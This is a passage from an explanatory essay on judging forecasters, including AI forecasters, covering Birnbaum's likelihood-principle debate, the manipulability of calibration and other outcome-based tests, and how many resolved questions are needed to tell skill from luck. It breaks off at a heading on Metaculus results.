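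Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, argued that the problem lies in Mayo's version of sufficiency. She applies sufficiency to the output of a method, such as the averaged *p*-value, but applies conditionality to the conclusion a person finally draws. If both principles apply to the conclusion, Birnbaum's proof holds. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, also defended Birnbaum, but he thought Mayo had changed the conditionality principle. Mayo (2014), in *Rejoinder*, answered that she and Dawid were using the same definition, and that her critics disagreed among themselves about the key principles.

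The critics seem to be right about the logic, though they disagree about where Mayo goes wrong. A frequentist who reports 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails treats two results of the combined experiment as different evidence. Birnbaum's sufficiency principle rules that out, even if the frequentist also calculated an average.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, raises a different objection. The proof connects the two plans through a chain of links, and he argues that accepting each link doesn't commit anyone to the whole chain. For example, 2 shares a factor greater than 1 with 6, and 6 shares one with 3, but 2 and 3 share none. Evans also shows that a broader form of conditionality, which covers more than coin tosses, yields the likelihood principle by itself once chains are allowed. In his example, this broader form permits two analyses of the same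 data. The estimate is correct 1/2 or 3/4 of the time in one analysis and 1/3 or 5/6 of the time in the other, depending on the true value of the parameter. Evans doubts that frequentists would call these the same evidence.

Peña and Berger answer that Birnbaum's links are equalities. If *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, then *a* equals *c*, but the same inference fails for sharing a factor. They also point out that Birnbaum needs conditionality only for a 50–50 coin toss between experiments, and that this narrow form doesn't connect Evans's two analyses. This answers the logical objection. Someone who finds the two analyses plainly unequal can still doubt the broader form of conditionality, but Birnbaum's proof doesn't require that form.

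Other critics accept the logic but restrict a premise. In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed applying sufficiency only to experiments that contain no coin toss or similar random choice, which prevents the judge from merging the heads and tails results. Gandenberger designed his new proof to get around such restrictions. It keeps conditionality and replaces sufficiency with a premise that he illustrates with a spinner. Half of the spinner is divided into regions marked R and the other half into regions marked S, but the sizes of the individual regions are unknown. You could spin it once, or you could toss a fair coin to choose R or S and then spin a smaller spinner with only those regions, in the same proportions. Any given region has the same chance of coming up either way, so Gandenberger takes the result to be the same evidence about the sizes, and it is hard to see what a frequentist could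 object to in that.

### Evidence and error rates

Even so, Gandenberger doesn't think frequentists have to give up their methods. The likelihood principle specifies when results are equal as evidence, so it gives a reason to abandon *p*-values only if a method is meant to measure evidence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded the standard theory of hypothesis testing, defended their tests as rules that limit how often people make mistakes in the long run.

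Peña and Berger, who consider Birnbaum's proof correct, give a case where long-run error rates are what matters. A factory repeatedly checks its production line with whichever of two instruments is free. It can better keep down the total cost of false alarms and missed faults by setting its error rate over both instruments together, contrary to the conditionality principle. Similarly, an organization that gives new AI forecasters the same qualifying test every year may care more about how often it approves a bad system than about the strength of the evidence in each case.

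Birnbaum himself eventually sided with the frequentists. Mayo recounts that by 1968 he found the likelihood principle plausible only when the parameter has just two possible values, both named in advance. He had come to think the principle allowed interpretations of data that would be seriously misleading with high probability. He wanted a concept of evidence under which a false hypothesis would rarely get strong support over a true one. Mayo wants this too, and considers it part of what "evidence" means. Her opponents consider it a separate virtue of a method, and a proof is unlikely to settle this disagreement.

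### Two principles about different things

Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, note that under both the likelihood principle and the prequential principle, conclusions depend only on the data observed. But the likelihood principle concerns a parameter in a model the judge already accepts. In the example, the judge assumes that the 12 questions are independent and share a single chance *θ*. The prequential principle concerns whether a forecaster is any good, which the judge can ask without accepting any model.

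Likelihood works well for comparing forecasters, but not for judging one forecaster alone. Dawid and Vovk point out that if two forecasters each derive their forecasts from a fixed probability distribution, the gambler's wealth in the betting test is the ratio of their likelihoods. But a single forecaster who says 50% on 12 questions gives every possible sequence of answers a probability of 1/4,096, so 12 yeses in a row get the same likelihood, and the same log score, as any mixture of yeses and noes. To count the 12 yeses against the forecasts, the judge has to compare them with a rival's or test a chosen feature of the data, such as the number of yeses. The *p*-value for that feature again depends on results that did not occur.

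The choice of rival also needs some care. With hindsight, anyone can invent a forecaster who gave 100% to everything that happened, and whose likelihood is 4,096 times that of the forecaster who said 50%. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis*, rejects some critics' claim that this discredits the likelihood principle. The principle compares values of a parameter within a model, and no single value of *θ* makes nine yeses and three noes certain. On the prequential view, the invented forecaster is ruled out even earlier, because it issued no forecasts.

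The prequential principle doesn't make the judge's stopping plan irrelevant either. Dawid and Vovk's test of the standardized error is reliable only because the judge waits until a fixed amount of uncertainty has accumulated. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) makes the related point that forecasting methods can be well calibrated in Dawid's sense without treating proportional likelihoods alike.

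Dawid has long treated the likelihood and prequential principles as related choices. In *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference* (1991), he describes each as a way to choose an "inferential model", the set of possibilities against which a statistician interprets the data. He argues that models that respect either principle typically also have a frequentist justification when there is a lot of data. He later called the prequential principle "a meta-principle more than a principle" in a conversation with Vovk and Shafer. Clarke and Yao likewise consider it compatible with both Bayesian and frequentist statistics, so a judge can adopt it without taking a side on Birnbaum's proof.

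### Checking the model

Suppose all nine yeses came first and the three noes came last. The likelihood function for *θ* is the same as for any other order. But this order suggests that the chance of a yes changed partway through, perhaps because a software update altered the kind of event the AI forecaster gives a 50% chance.

A judge can test whether the chance stayed constant. Under the 12-question plan, nine yeses and three noes can occur in 220 orders, and only two of them keep all the yeses together and all the noes together. If the chance never changed, the probability of such a split is 1 in 110. Under the third-no plan, the sequence must end in a no, so only one of 55 possible orders qualifies. The test therefore appears to violate the likelihood principle twice, because it uses orders that did not occur and its result depends on the stopping plan.

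Evans (2014), in his *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, says he has heard people conclude that statisticians shouldn't check their models at all. Although he is a Bayesian, he rejects this because checking models against data is how statisticians control the effects of their own subjective choices. Mayo agrees. In her view, the likelihood principle applies only once the judge has accepted the model, so checking the model can't violate it. Gandenberger observes that some prominent Bayesians check models this way too, so the sampling plan can affect which model they adopt and therefore what they conclude.

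This leaves room for model checking, but it greatly reduces what the likelihood principle can do for someone judging forecasters, because the forecasts themselves are the model in question. The judge could build a larger model in which the chance of a yes may change after some question, and apply the principle within it, but then someone would have to check the larger model.

### What the record should include

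Frequentists want to know how an evaluator arrived at a result, including when the evaluation stopped and how many attempts there were. *Statistical "reforms" without philosophy are blind* (2015), a post on Mayo's blog, says an advantage of *p*-values is that they change with cherry-picking, multiple testing and stopping rules, which don't affect likelihood ratios.

In one of Mayo's examples, a researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which happens at measurement 169. If the researcher had planned to take 169 measurements, the *p*-value would be 0.05. But even if the true value is zero, this researcher was certain to get such a result eventually. Cox thought this was enough to refute the likelihood principle, under which the stopping rule is irrelevant.

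How misleading the result is depends on how the researcher chooses the alternative to zero. The value that fits the data best has a likelihood about 6.8 times that of zero, and the researcher was bound to reach that ratio eventually. If the researcher had named a single alternative in advance, the chance of ever reaching 6.8 would have been at most 1 in 6.8, the same limit that applies to a gambler betting against a correct forecaster. So likelihood ratios protect against stopping at a convenient time, as long as the researcher picks the alternative before seeing the data.

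They offer less protection against selective reporting, which is easy with AI forecasters because a developer can run one model many times with different instructions. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions that answer yes or no at random. Each has a 7.3% chance of getting at least 9 out of 12 questions right. If their guesses are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one version does so, and the developer can then publish that result without disclosing the others.

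If the 20 attempts are repeated runs of one system, the likelihood principle gives readers good grounds to object, because all 20 runs are data about the same parameter and the developer has hidden most of them. The principle helps less if the attempts are 20 different systems, each with its own accuracy. For a system that got nine right, 75% accuracy has 4.8 times the likelihood of 50% accuracy, no matter how many other systems failed. A Bayesian can allow for this by starting out skeptical of every system, while a frequentist would want the published report to include the number of systems tried.

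### How far betting tests help

Betting tests meet the frequentist demand about stopping because the limit on a gambler's chance of multiplying his money holds whenever the judge stops. Under either plan, a gambler who backs a rival forecast of 75% on each of the 12 questions turns $1 into $4.80, which matches the likelihood ratio in the table. If 50% is the right forecast, his chance of ever reaching $4.80 is at most 21%.

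Betting doesn't prevent selective reporting. Suppose 20 gamblers each start with $1 and follow different rivals of a forecaster, and the evaluator reports only the one who ends up with $20. If the forecaster is correct, each gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, but those limits add up to 1 across all 20 gamblers, so the forecaster has no guaranteed protection. The evaluator can fix this by dividing one dollar among the gamblers in advance. Each then starts with 5 cents, and one who multiplies his money by 20 has just $1. If the other 19 lost everything, the group has only broken even, and there is no evidence against the forecaster. Similarly, if a gambler loses his dollar and starts again with a new one, the evaluator has to count both dollars.

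That remedy works only if the evaluator discloses all 20 gamblers. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023), which develops a test that permits stopping at any time, acknowledges that the test's agreement with the prequential principle isn't enough to justify using it. To guard against selective reporting, a judge who ignores how an AI forecaster works still needs a complete record of the forecasts it issued, including those its developer would rather leave out. If a developer has to submit forecasts to a public benchmark before the outcomes are known, it is harder to drop the bad ones later. But a developer can still enter many versions and advertise the best, so readers need to know how many there were.

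## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a test based on outcomes?

A complete record keeps a developer from hiding bad forecasts, but it doesn't show why the forecaster made each forecast. A test is manipulable if someone who knows nothing about the subject can be nearly sure of passing it by choosing forecasts purely for that purpose. Many well-known tests are manipulable, including calibration, although the research began with a proof that calibration is sometimes impossible.

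### A sequence that defeats any fixed rule

Dawid's calibration theorem implies that a forecaster with consistent beliefs must expect to be calibrated. Dawid left open whether any set of beliefs would guarantee that she is calibrated, whatever happens. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none would. For any rule that turns past outcomes into a forecast, he described a world in which the true chance depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, the true chance is 80% when the rule gives 30%, and 40% when it gives 60%. A forecaster who follows the rule in that world is miscalibrated at every number she keeps using.

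In a comment on Oakes's paper, Dawid used a simpler sequence, in which the event happens exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50%. Her average forecast is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points, both on the days she forecasts below 50% and on the other days. Her Brier score is never better than 0.25, the score she would get by forecasting 50% every day.

This is consistent with Dawid's theorem, because she considers such a sequence almost impossible. She gave each actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2, so by her own forecasts the first 20 together had a chance of less than one in a million. But anyone who knows her rule can work out each forecast in advance, and therefore each outcome.

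### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can escape this trap by randomizing her forecasts. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) reports that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomized forecasts can be calibrated against every possible sequence of outcomes. Even if an opponent picks the outcomes and knows her method and all her past forecasts, he has to pick today's outcome before seeing today's random draw.

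In one simple procedure of this kind, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. For each number, she keeps a running total of the events that happened on the days she stated it, minus the events those forecasts implied. If some number has a total of zero, she states that number. Otherwise, since the total for 0% can't be negative and the total for 100% can't be positive, there must be two neighboring numbers where the lower one has a positive total and the higher one a negative total. She picks between those two at random.

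Suppose the total is +6 for 30% and −3 for 40%. She says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3, so the number with the larger error is less likely to come up. This works because the sum of the squared totals, now 36 + 9 = 45, can then grow only slowly. It rises by 0.8 on average if the event happens and by 0.5 if it doesn't. If she were certain to say 30%, the opponent could make the event happen and raise the sum by 8.9. In the long run, no total exceeds about 4% of the number of days on average, and she can lower that limit by using more finely spaced numbers.

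A forecaster can pass a calibration test using only arithmetic, without looking at the questions, so calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that a judge looking for expertise should use the Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration.

They also give an easy way to improve on any poorly calibrated forecaster, which is to replace each of her forecasts with the frequency of events on earlier days when she gave the same forecast. In the ten-question example, Cleo said 90% and 10% where the frequencies were 60% and 20%. Over a long record of the same kind, this method would turn her forecasts into Ben's, and anyone who can see Cleo's forecasts could apply it without knowing anything about the subject.

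### Hedging to look calibrated

Rewarding calibration can also make an expert less useful. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that rewarding it over a short run encourages forecasters to hedge.

Suppose a weather forecaster has said 50% on nine days, and it rained on four of them. For the tenth day, she has good evidence of a 90% chance of rain. If she says 50% again and it rains, she'll have five rainy days out of ten, which is perfect calibration. If she says 90%, that forecast will be in a group by itself, where the frequency of rain can only be 0% or 100%. Her expected squared calibration error over the ten days is about 0.001 if she says 50% and about 0.012 if she says 90%. Rewarding calibration therefore gives her an incentive to withhold what she knows. The Brier score doesn't create this incentive, because it is proper.

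### Sandroni's theorem

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that the problem extends far beyond calibration.

Suppose a judge fixes the number of questions and chooses a fair test based on the forecasts and outcomes. Fair here means that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can then randomize her forecasts so that she passes with a probability as close to 95% as she likes, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

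Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a version of the proof. It goes like this:

1. Treat the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. With 10 yes-or-no questions, he has 1,024 sequences to choose from. She wins if she passes.
2. Suppose he has to go first, and must reveal the odds with which he will pick each sequence. Those odds are then the true probabilities. She can work out the right forecast for each question from them, so she has become an informed forecaster, and she passes with a probability of at least 95%.
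3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player in this kind of game loses nothing by going first, as long as he reveals only his odds and not the result of his random draw.
4. So she can go first instead. She has some way of randomizing that wins with a probability of almost 95% whatever he does. Since he could pick any single sequence for certain, her guarantee covers every sequence.

The theorem applies to the betting test. Suppose a forecaster passes unless a gambler turns $1 into $20 by betting at her odds. An informed forecaster passes at least 95% of the time, so an ignorant one can too by randomizing her forecasts. If she knows that the gambler bets according to a particular rival's forecasts, she can copy them instead of randomizing, and the gambler's wealth stays at $1.

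A judge can therefore infer much less from a pass. A fail still counts against a forecaster, because an informed one rarely fails. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate the problem with a contract. Say a client pays $1,000 for forecasts and charges a $10,000 penalty if they fail the test. An informed forecaster expects to make at least $500. The client hopes the penalty will deter everyone else, but an ignorant forecaster who can manipulate the test expects to make almost $500 however events turn out, so she signs too.

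The theorem shows what a strategic forecaster could do, but it isn't evidence that any current AI forecaster does this. As Sandroni and Shmaya point out, these proofs show that a manipulating strategy exists but not how to construct it, so they don't provide a usable method for most tests, though calibration is an exception.

### Infinite records

Even an infinite record need not expose an ignorant forecaster. Shmaya (2008) proved in *Many inspections are manipulable* that, under two conditions, such a forecaster can pass any fair test of an infinite record on every sequence of outcomes.

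For the theorem to apply, the test must be a Borel function. This includes any test built in countably many operations from facts about finite stretches of the record, such as a test of long-run averages. Each forecast must also be about something that resolves after a finite number of steps. That number can vary and has no upper limit, so a judge can't avoid the theorem by asking for ten-year forecasts.

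Shmaya found exceptions when either condition fails, but they have no practical use. One is a test that he could define only with the axiom of choice. In another, the forecaster repeatedly states the probability that infinitely many events will happen, and passes if her forecasts converge to the right answer. No strategy guarantees her more than a 50% chance of passing, but nobody will ever see the answer.

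### Forecasts for histories that did not occur

A judge who gives up the prequential principle can ask the forecaster not only for the forecasts issued but for a complete plan, with a forecast for each question after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni used such plans to construct a fair test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing.

In a simplified version, the judge looks at the run of noes at the start of the record. For each plan, *t* is the smallest number for which the plan implies a chance of at most 5% that the record starts with at least *t* noes and has a yes later. The forecaster fails if the record fits that description, so an informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time. For someone who always says 50%, *t* is 5, because the chance is 1/16 for four noes and 1/32 for five.

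Suppose an ignorant forecaster draws her plan at random. Each plan has its own *t*, and some number, say 10,000, is larger than *t* for 99% of the plans she might draw. If the record starts with 10,000 noes and then has a yes, she fails with a probability of at least 99%. A sequence like this exists however she randomizes. To calculate *t*, the judge needs to know what she would have said if the noes had continued, even if the first yes came on day three.

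Olszewski and Sandroni's own test does the same around infinitely many sequences, so that she can fail after any beginning, and an informed forecaster passes with probability one. The judge has to look ahead in the plan. An earlier paper, *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008), considered judges who use forecasts for other histories, but only up to the moment of rejection. Those tests are still manipulable.

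The ignorant forecaster can still put off failure for as long as she likes. In the simplified test, she could forecast 0% for the first 1,000 questions and 100% for the next one. Then *t* is 1,001, and none of the first 1,000 outcomes can make her fail. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that the problem remains even if the judge sensibly adds a second test to catch such a plan. For any fair test and any number of questions fixed in advance, some randomized strategy makes her almost as likely as an informed forecaster to get through that many questions without failing.

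This matters for AI forecasters because a judge can find out what an AI would have forecast under another history by running copies of it, giving each one different invented news, and recording the answers. Nobody can do this properly with a human forecaster, who has lived through only one history. The judge could collect a complete plan for 10 yes-or-no questions, which has 1,023 forecasts, but could only take a sample for 500 questions.

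But with a finite record, a forecaster who knows nothing can still pass a fair test that asks for these extra answers. The four steps of the minimax argument still work if the forecaster submits a plan instead of a list of forecasts. Once the opponent reveals his odds, the forecaster can derive the whole correct plan from them, including the forecasts for histories that won't occur, and the opponent still has only a finite number of sequences to choose from. The argument also assumes, in the judge's favor, that the AI's answers about invented histories are what it would really have said.

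Olszewski and Sandroni say that their test poses a difficulty for the prequential principle, since a judge has to abandon the principle to use such a test. The difficulty seems small in practice, because every real record is finite, and abandoning the principle gives the judge no protection when the record is finite.

An ignorant forecaster may pass even a test that uses an infinite record. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that she can't be sure of passing their test, not that she is likely to fail it. They also proved that, for any probability distribution over sequences, she has a strategy that will probably pass on a set of sequences with nearly all of the probability. The sequences on which she fails may be like the 10,000 noes followed by a yes, which hardly anyone would expect to see.

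### Keeping the test secret

So far the forecaster has known the test in advance, but she doesn't need to know exactly which test the judge will use. If the judge picks from several tests at random and she knows the odds, the same minimax argument gives her a strategy. If she can't anticipate the judge's choice, she may fail.

Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two yes-or-no questions, which together have four possible results. For each result there is a test that a forecaster fails only if that result occurs and she had given it a probability below 5/8. An informed forecaster passes any of these tests with a probability of at least 3/8. A forecaster who knows nothing can choose her forecast at random, but no forecast can give 5/8 or more to two results, so there is always some result that she gives less than 5/8 at least three-quarters of the time. If the judge uses the test for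 that result, and it occurs, she passes with a probability of at most 1/4.

The error rates in this example are far too high for a real test, but the example still gives a judge some reason not to publish every detail of a test.

### Assuming something about the world

The judge can also relax the demand that an informed forecaster pass no matter what the true probabilities are. Suppose everyone agrees that 100 questions are unrelated and have the same true probability. A forecaster who claims to know that probability has to state it at the start. The judge compares her with the learner from the coin example, who forecasts (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* events in *n* questions. She passes if she gave the full sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the learner did.

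The learner's forecasts make every total from 0 to 100 events equally likely. A forecaster who knows the true chance beats the learner about 95% of the time or slightly more. But any single number an ignorant forecaster might name beats the learner on at most 21 of the 101 totals. If she says 50%, for instance, she passes only if between 40 and 60 events happen. So however she randomizes, there is some true chance for which she passes no more than 21% of the time.

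Sandroni's argument fails here at the second step. If the opponent mixes several true chances, the right forecasts require learning from the outcomes as they arrive, and the rules don't allow the forecaster to submit such forecasts. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto 2019) shows more generally that a judge can screen out ignorant forecasters with finite data exactly when some mixture of the permitted processes gives forecasts very far from those of each individual permitted process. Processes in which each outcome depends only on the one before it meet this condition. Pomatto also proved that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing an informed forecaster, some comparison of this kind is at least as hard to manipulate as any other test.

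A small change in the assumptions can undo this. Sandroni and Shmaya consider exchangeable processes, in which the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Such a process is equivalent to drawing a chance at random from some distribution, then using that same chance for every outcome. An informed forecaster now knows the distribution but not the chance. If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, she will make exactly the same forecasts as the learner, so the judge can no longer fail people for making them. With any fixed number of questions, every fair test is manipulable again.

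Sandroni and Shmaya found a fair test for exchangeable processes that can't be manipulated and uses only the forecasts issued and the outcomes, but it needs an infinite record. Such a record shows the true chance exactly, and the forecasts show which distribution the forecaster had in mind. Surprisingly, no finite record is enough for such a test, even though a long enough one can determine the chance as closely as anyone likes.

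All of these tests depend on the judge's assumption. If it is wrong, a forecaster who knows the truth may fail because the rules exclude that truth. The assumption that every event has the same chance might suit repeated measurements of the same kind, but it would be hard to defend for a mix of questions about elections, wars and interest rates.

### Beating a benchmark

A more practical approach is to require the forecaster to beat a benchmark, such as someone who always says 50%. She passes only if she gives the recorded outcomes at least 20 times the probability that the benchmark gives them. In betting terms, she is now the gambler and has to turn $1 into $20 at the benchmark's odds. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, her chance of doing this is at most 1 in 20 however she randomizes, so there must be some sequence on which she passes at most 5% of the time.

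Olszewski and Sandroni analyzed this test in their work on strategic manipulation. It works with finite data and doesn't use the forecasts someone would have made if earlier outcomes had been different. If the true chance is always either 80% or 20%, a forecaster who knows which applies to each question passes about 94% of the time with 50 questions. But the judge has to accept that some informed forecasters will fail. If the true chances are all close to 50%, even perfect knowledge gives a forecaster no way to beat the benchmark.

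The required margin matters because, as Pomatto shows, an ignorant forecaster can easily pass if she only has to do slightly better than the benchmark. With 10 yes-or-no questions, she picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others 1/1,023. The benchmark gives every sequence 1/1,024, so she beats it unless the sequence she excluded occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. Half the time, she would give a probability of 50.05% to the first outcome that occurs and 50% to each one after that.

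Always saying 50% is also a weak benchmark, since someone who knows only the base rates can often beat it easily. The market price, where there is one, is harder to beat. Ranking AI forecasters by Brier score isn't a fair test in Sandroni's sense either, because an informed forecaster gets a poor score when events are truly unpredictable. The impossibility theorems therefore don't imply that an ignorant system can be sure of a high rank.

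### Several forecasters

A test can also use another forecaster as the benchmark. Pomatto describes a 2008 test by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that assumes at least one of two forecasters is informed and compares the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. As in the betting test, the chance that an informed forecaster's rival ever gets 20 times ahead is at most 1 in 20. If their forecasts keep differing substantially, the informed forecaster pulls ahead, and a finite number of questions is enough to identify her. An ignorant forecaster can't prepare for this test, because she would have to match a rival whose forecasts already reflect what is likely to happen.

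In the same year, Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed grouping questions by the combination of forecasts they received and checking each forecaster's calibration within each group. In the ten-question example, Ana said 40% every time and was perfectly calibrated overall. But three events happened on the five questions where Ben said 60%, so Ben's 60% was exactly right and Ana was 20 points too low. The judge can see from this comparison that Ana was missing something. But Feinberg and Stewart's guarantees concern infinite records, so a judge can't use them to work out how many questions would be enough.

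Both approaches work best when an informed forecaster is present. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein's judge compares two ignorant forecasters, one of them may still win. Forecasters also have to submit at the same time, or the ignorant one can copy the informed one.

### Limits on computation

An ignorant forecaster may have a winning strategy that would take too long to compute. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a test by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra that uses only issued forecasts and takes a lot of computation to manipulate.

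A similar test relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Suppose the early outcomes, read as ones and zeros, spell out the product of two large primes, and the later outcomes spell out the two primes, smaller one first. The forecaster fails if this happens and she had given the correct primes a probability below 5%. The test is fair because an informed forecaster rarely fails it. Only one continuation is correct, and she gives it less than 5% only when its true chance is that low. But to be safe on every sequence, an ignorant forecaster must give at least 5% to the correct primes for almost any product. She could then find the primes by drawing a few dozen random continuations from her own forecasts, so she must be able to factor large numbers.

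This works with finite data, and it shows that a strategy can exist without being practical. But it offers little reassurance about ordinary tests, because real events don't encode factoring problems, and a forecaster can manipulate the calibration test with a few running totals and a random number generator.

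## How many resolved questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

A good benchmark, such as the market price, is hard to beat by manipulation, but a forecaster can still beat it by luck. Over a short record, even forecasters who are slightly worse than the market often beat it. A judge therefore needs to know how many questions must resolve before a lead is good evidence of skill.

### The sample size

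Suppose a forecaster says *p*, the market says *b*, and the true chance of the event is *q*. Her lead on the question is the market's squared error minus her own:

lead = (*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = *b*² − *p*² − 2(*b* − *p*)*x*

Only the outcome *x* is uncertain, and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). So:

variance of the lead = 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use this formula to work out how many questions a judge needs. Over *n* unrelated questions of this kind, the average lead has a standard error of 2|*b* − *p*|√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which is the typical size of the luck in it. Call the forecaster's true average lead her edge. The judge wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no edge, so the observed lead has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. The judge also wants to detect a real edge 80% of the time, so the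 edge has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that line. Together these make 2.487 standard errors, which gives:

*n* = (2.487 / edge)² × 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)²

If *q* is 0.5 and the two forecasts are 15 percentage points apart, *n* is about 0.139 divided by the square of the edge.

| True edge in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | about 350 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |
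| 0.005 | about 5,600 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. These figures assume that the judge fixes the number of questions in advance and that the probabilities aren't tiny. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect edges over a good market price to be between 0.01 and 0.03. In January 2026, the best AI systems trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.017. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 480 shared questions under the same assumptions.

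An edge of 0.01 can represent a fairly large difference in accuracy. If the forecaster always states the true chance, her edge is the square of the market's error, so an edge of 0.01 means the market is off by 10 percentage points on every question. If the true chances are 50%, the judge needs about 620 questions to detect that edge, or about 2,500 if the market is off by only 5 points.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest reducing the number of questions needed by scoring only those on which the AI forecaster clearly disagrees with the market. They argue that bolder forecasts shrink the standard error, but in their own formula the standard error grows with the disagreement. Dropping the other questions doesn't help much either, because where the two forecasts agree, the lead is zero and the question adds nothing to the total lead or its variance.

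The Foresight Arena benchmark compares AI forecasters with prices on the prediction market Polymarket, with 50 planned rounds of about seven questions each. The paper's leaderboard lists Claude, GPT and other models, but the results come from a simulation and the names are only labels, even though the introduction calls the results live. The top simulated forecaster led the market by 0.0049 after 50 rounds, or about 350 questions, which was not statistically significant. Given how much the simulated scores varied, it would take about 1,200 questions to detect an edge that small reliably.

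Bosse, who works for Metaculus, found similar limits in a simulation that used the log score. He compared a perfect forecaster, who always stated the true chance, with others whose forecasts contained random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the perfect forecaster's lead was significant less than half the time. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

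### Does the best forecaster win a tournament?

Luck matters more when there are many contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments of 100 questions with true chances from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed number of percentage points, up or down at random. With only two contestants, the better one usually won. A contestant who was off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 about 78% of the time, and one who was off by 20 about 92% of the time.

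Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestant never won.

Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has a worse expected score, 0.26, but over 100 questions that score has a standard deviation of 0.01, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected score of 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.02 over 100 questions.

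In general, an error of *e* adds *e*² to the score on average, while the effect of luck is proportional to *e*, so when *e* is small, luck can improve the score by much more than the error worsens it. A contestant whose luck is three standard deviations better than average scores 0.25 + *e*² − 0.3*e*, which is lowest, and therefore best, when *e* is 15 points. With 300 contestants, someone may well be that lucky. Luck can't help the most accurate contestants as much, because they all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score.

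The result depends on having some almost perfect forecasters. When Aldous set the smallest error at 10 or 15 points instead of 0, the best contestants became the most likely to win, though they still won less often than one might expect. He also warns that the simulated contestants make independent errors. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so luck does less to separate their scores. The errors of AI forecasters are probably even more alike, since many of them use the same few language models.

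Superforecasters got the title by doing well in tournaments, and Aldous thinks the assumption that this shows ability deserves some scrutiny. But he also quotes research in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years. That is much better evidence of skill than the original wins, because the researchers chose whom to follow before the later results came in.

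### Correlated questions

The sample sizes above apply to unrelated questions, but tournaments often contain groups of related ones. In its early AI tournaments, Metaculus split numerical questions into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether US GDP growth would exceed 2% and whether it would exceed 4%. If the chances are 50% and 20%, the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5.

Suppose the questions come in groups of *m*, and any two leads in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*. If each lead has variance *v*, the total for the group has variance *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρv*, which is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for unrelated questions. So *n* questions are worth only this many unrelated ones:

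effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For example, 350 questions in 50 groups of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 88 unrelated questions. The judge would need 1,400 questions grouped this way to get as much evidence as from 350 unrelated ones.

The correlation in the formula is between the leads, so it also depends on the forecasts. If the forecaster is above the market on both GDP questions, strong growth helps her twice. If she is above it on one and below it on the other, her luck on the two partly cancels out.

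Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend cluster-robust standard errors to allow for such groups. In a simple version, the judge averages the leads within each group and measures how much those averages vary. The judge must know which questions belong together but doesn't need to know *ρ*. In ForecastBench, each dataset question can have up to eight dates to forecast, and those forecasts clearly belong together.

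A weak correlation across all the questions is harder to notice and can weaken the evidence more. Suppose an AI forecaster is slightly more pessimistic than the market about everything, and the tournament takes place during a recession. If every pair of leads has a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,400 questions provide as much evidence as about 93 independent ones, and adding more questions can never raise that number above 100. The judge needs results from other periods, because more questions from the same few months add almost nothing.

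### The Metaculus results

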